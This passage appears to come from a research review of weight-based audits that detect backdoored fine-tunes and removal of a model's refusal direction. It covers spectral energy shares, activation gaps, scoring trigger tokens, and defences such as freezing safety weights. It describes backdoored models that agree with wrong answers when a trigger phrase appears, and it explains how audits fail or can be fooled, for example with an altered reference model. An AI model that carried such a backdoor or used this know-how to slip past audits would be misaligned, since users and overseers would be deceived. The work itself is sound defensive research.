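Four of the five adapters reached 100%. The fifth had triggers that included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared often in the ordinary chats. Other trigger words gave much better results. Detection was less reliable after full fine-tuning, possibly because full updates spread their energy over more directions, so the backdoor's direction may not be among the top 20.

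The most useful direction for detecting a trigger may not be the strongest in its matrix. In one model trained by reinforcement learning, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it ranked only twelfth in strength. The size of the change in activations was also an unreliable sign. When Zhong and Raghunathan used it as the test on five such models, it detected between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch detected at least 98.7%.

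In tests on three models trained to forget or avoid certain topics, WeightWatch flagged 91% and 95% of exchanges about those topics in two of the models but only 36% in the third.

To audit ordinary models, Zhong and Raghunathan passed a large set of chats through popular instruction-tuned models and read the ones that gave the most extreme values. For OLMo, many of these chats asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which they traced to a dataset used to fine-tune the model. The method can show what fine-tuning emphasised, but it can't reveal a backdoor before release unless the trigger appears in the test chats.

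### Combining weights with activations

A spectral audit can also look for removal of the refusal direction from a weight matrix. This edit is a rank-one change, so if it is the only change to the model, the top-1 energy share of the update should be close to 100%, far above the shares in Altaf's instruction updates.

In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) based an audit on this difference. ("Abliterated" is a common name for models with their refusal direction removed.) The audit averages the top-1 energy share over the attention and MLP output matrices in the middle layers. It combines this with an activation gap, the distance between harmful and harmless requests along the reference model's refusal direction. Dividing the suspect model's gap by the reference model's gives a ratio near 1 if refusal is intact and lower if someone has removed it.

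Each measure detects something the other misses. The energy share ignores sign, so it can't distinguish removing refusal from strengthening it. The activation gap can distinguish them, but it tracks only one direction. It misses some edits that remove several directions, and some models in which refusal is determined during reasoning, after the audit measures their activations. The energy share stayed high in both cases.

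Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public models that no longer refused and 37 harmless ones, including fine-tunes and merges. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns come from setting the cutoff without one family of models and then testing it on that family.

| Measure | AUROC | Altered models detected | False alarms |
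|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Top-1 energy share | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

The combined audit's AUROC is slightly higher than that of the energy share alone, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.005 to 0.09. On new families, however, it detected many more altered models at the same false-alarm rate.

An 11% false-alarm rate is a serious problem if altered models are rare. If 100 of 10,000 uploaded models were altered, the audit would flag about 90 of them and about 1,090 harmless models, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. Hurtado recommends using a flag as a reason to review a model, not to reject it.

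The harmless set also contained no models trained to refuse more. Such training can produce a low-rank update too, so the true false-alarm rate may be higher. A single classifier labelled which models had stopped refusing, although a second classifier mostly agreed with it.

Hurtado also reports that the top-1 energy share stayed high in six full fine-tunes of Qwen models, even as the models stopped refusing. This is surprising given the low shares in Altaf's full fine-tunes. Training on a narrow set of compliant answers may produce a more concentrated update than general instruction training, but six runs on one model family are too few to establish this.

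### Reading a trigger from the weights

An inspector who finds that a model has a backdoor still needs to know what triggers it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to find out without running the suspect model. The method asks how strongly the update would respond to each token in the vocabulary. If x is the vector that a token produces at the entrance to a matrix, the token's score is the length of ΔWx, and

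‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

A token scores highly if its vector lies along strong read directions. This repeats the search with a known read direction for about 50,000 tokens. Khilar runs the trusted original model to get the vectors, then averages the scores over the matrices that read from the residual stream at each point in the early layers.

The raw scores are almost useless because a token's high score evidently depends mostly on the original model. When Khilar ranked all the tokens using two unrelated harmless fine-tunes of the same model, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts each token's average score over several harmless fine-tunes and divides the result by the usual variation. In all three test cases, the adjusted scores identified part of the trigger and the raw scores did not.

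The main test used models trained to answer questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with whatever answer the user suggested, even if it was wrong. The training data also contained similar phrases that had no such effect, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual opening. For all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, the top-scoring token was part of the trigger. An inspector could then test likely completions of the trigger.

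The scores reveal a trace of the backdoor, but they don't identify the weights that make it work, so they can't show which weights to repair. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger still ranked first even though training had destroyed the backdoor.

The method also produced two false alarms in a test where the harmless models had different training settings. Both flagged models were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and scored slightly above the detection cutoff. Rescaling each update to a standard norm removed the false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model.

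All the models had at most half a billion parameters, and the triggers appeared in an eighth of the training examples, so rarer triggers in larger models may be much harder to find. Khilar cites another weights-only method, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

### Training a model to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about another network's weights. The model, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, receives each row of the other network's weight matrices as if it were a token. Its training examples were tiny networks with harmless faults such as inactive neurons, and none had a backdoor.

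The reader then examined 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors, without a reference model. On the simplest kind of backdoor, its AUROC was 0.93, and it caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. On a mixture of four kinds, its AUROC was 0.81.

A fixed spectral measure can work very well on the change it was designed for and fail on others. One hand-built statistic combined the strength of certain attention matrices with the concentration of their singular values. It had an AUROC of 0.93 on the kind of backdoor that relies on those matrices, but about 0.5 or lower on two other kinds. The reader scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four kinds of backdoor.

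The tiny networks had only about 2,000 weights. A model with eight billion weights is four million times larger, and the reader could not process that many rows directly. Kabra and colleagues suggest compressing the weights first, but no one knows whether the signs of a backdoor would survive compression.

### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

If a small set of weights supports refusal, a developer might protect it by freezing those weights. Wei and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They froze the weights that scored highest for safety and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions and answers. Such fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when none of the examples is harmful. The table gives the attack success rate after training on 10, 50 or 100 examples.

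| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only when there was very little training. Even then, part of the benefit may have come from having fewer weights to train. Freezing a random set of the same size would test this. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism, which fits the other evidence that many different sets of weights can change refusal.

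A change in a watched weight may be a useful warning, but finding no change in the watched weights is not evidence that refusal is intact. With 48% of the weights frozen, the model still answered 94% of the harmful requests, and an inspector who looked only at the frozen weights would have found no change.

### Spreading safety over more neurons

Developers can train a model to refuse without relying on a few important neurons, rather than trying to protect those neurons. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) switch off the MLP neurons most closely linked to safety whenever the model trains on a harmful request, so it has to learn to refuse using the rest of the network. On harmless requests, the neurons stay on, and the model learns to match the original model's answers so that it doesn't start refusing everything.

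Ying and colleagues tested ten models after training. They found each model's new safety neurons and removed those, instead of the ones they had switched off during training. Before the training, removing safety neurons led to harmful answers to between 80 and 279 of 313 requests, depending on the model. Afterwards, the range was 1 to 44. Removing more neurons did not necessarily bring the harmful answers back. One three-billion-parameter model produced no valid answers when they removed 10% of its neurons.

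In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed safety neurons, starting with the most influential, while training the model to prefer safe replies. In four models, removing safety neurons after this training had much less effect than in the original model, even when three times as many were removed. Removing the refusal direction also had much less effect, although the training had targeted neurons, not directions. This suggests that refusal can become less concentrated in a few neurons and in a single direction at the same time.

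Neither study tested whether the models keep refusing after someone fine-tunes them on harmful examples. Wei and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that the models would, since fine-tuning can alter refusal without changing the original safety weights.

These defences might still make audits easier. If removing refusal takes a larger edit, the edit is more likely to exceed the detection thresholds. But inspectors would have no short list of safety neurons to watch. Measuring the norm of the smallest edit that removes refusal, before and after the defensive training, would show how much the defence helps inspectors.

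### False alarms from harmless adapters

Harmless adapters are a major source of false alarms in spectral audits. An adapter's limited rank sets a minimum for its top-1 energy share. At rank 8, the minimum is 12.5%, which is above the averages for Altaf's full instruction updates. A harmless rank-one adapter has a share of 100% in every matrix it changes, the same as an edit that removes refusal. Hurtado found that energy share, used alone, flagged harmless low-rank edits too often.

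An inspector who knows that an update came from an adapter should compare it with other adapters. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five spectral statistics for each of the four types of attention matrix and trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers. The classifier separated backdoored adapters from harmless ones with 100% accuracy in three families of models. But it needed labelled examples of backdoored adapters, which an inspector may not have for a new kind of attack.

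Perfect separation can also result from a simple difference in the size of the updates. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) separated its backdoored and harmless adapters perfectly by size alone. Size depends on the learning rate and length of training as well as the data, and a difference in learning rate caused Khilar's false alarms. A detector based on size may therefore need recalibrating for each base model and training method.

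A stricter test leaves one kind of attack out of the detector's training and then checks whether the detector can find it. *Z-PEFT* (2026) does this with 13,300 adapters that cover several types of model and attack. The results are a better guide to how a detector will perform on an unfamiliar upload.

### The need for a trusted reference

Most of these audits rely on the right reference model. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

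An audit may still work when the reference model is slightly wrong. Hurtado compared an altered Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained model instead of the original chat model. The difference then included all the ordinary chat training, which lowered the top-1 energy share from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still detected the alteration.

An altered reference is much more damaging. If the reference is the suspect model itself, the update is zero and the activation ratio is exactly 1, so the model looks untouched. Hurtado also audited two altered models against related models that already had refusal removed, and the audit missed both. The person who uploads a model therefore can't be trusted to vouch for its reference. Hurtado recommends a hash signed by the original publisher, or a record of the model's origin secured by hardware. A hash can confirm that the inspector is subtracting the right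 weights, though it can't explain a change.

Even with a trusted reference, someone who knows how an audit works may be able to get an altered model past it, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a flag.

### What a combined audit should measure

After confirming the reference, an inspector should measure the norm of each matrix's update relative to the original weights. This shows which parts of the model changed and is needed to interpret the other measurements. The inspector should then record the largest individual changes, the energy in each row and column, and the singular values, since each can reveal edits that the others miss.

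An auditor should compare the results with those from several harmless fine-tunes of the same original model. These should include adapters if the suspect model might be one, and should be rescaled to the same norm so that a difference in learning rate isn't mistaken for tampering.

A combined audit should also look along directions that already have a known effect. The reference model supplies its own refusal direction r, and for each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the inspector can calculate

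c = (rᵀΔW)·(rᵀW) / ‖rᵀW‖²

This number, c, is −1 if an edit has removed everything the matrix writes along r, 0 if it has left that part unchanged on balance, and +1 if it has doubled it. Unlike the singular values, c distinguishes removing refusal from strengthening it. If the weights in a 4,096×4,096 matrix change independently by about a tenth of their typical size, c varies by only about 0.0016, so even a 1% reduction along r would stand out. But ordinary fine-tuning may shift c systematically, so it needs the same comparison with harmless models. It would also miss changes that stop the model from recognising harmful requests or that affect refusal along other directions.

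The audit therefore also has to measure behaviour. Comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests can show whether the refusal signal still forms, and testing the model's replies can show whether it still refuses. Neither test is likely to reveal a backdoor without its trigger, but token scores such as Khilar's could help. Reducing a suspicious update to its strongest direction may also expose some hidden behaviours, as it did in AuditBench.

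Researchers could test how well the combination works by applying rank-one edits, sparse edits and full fine-tunes that all reduce refusal by the same amount, and recording which measurements detect each one. The harmless models in the test should include merged adapters and models trained to refuse more, because a spectral audit is most likely to flag these by mistake.
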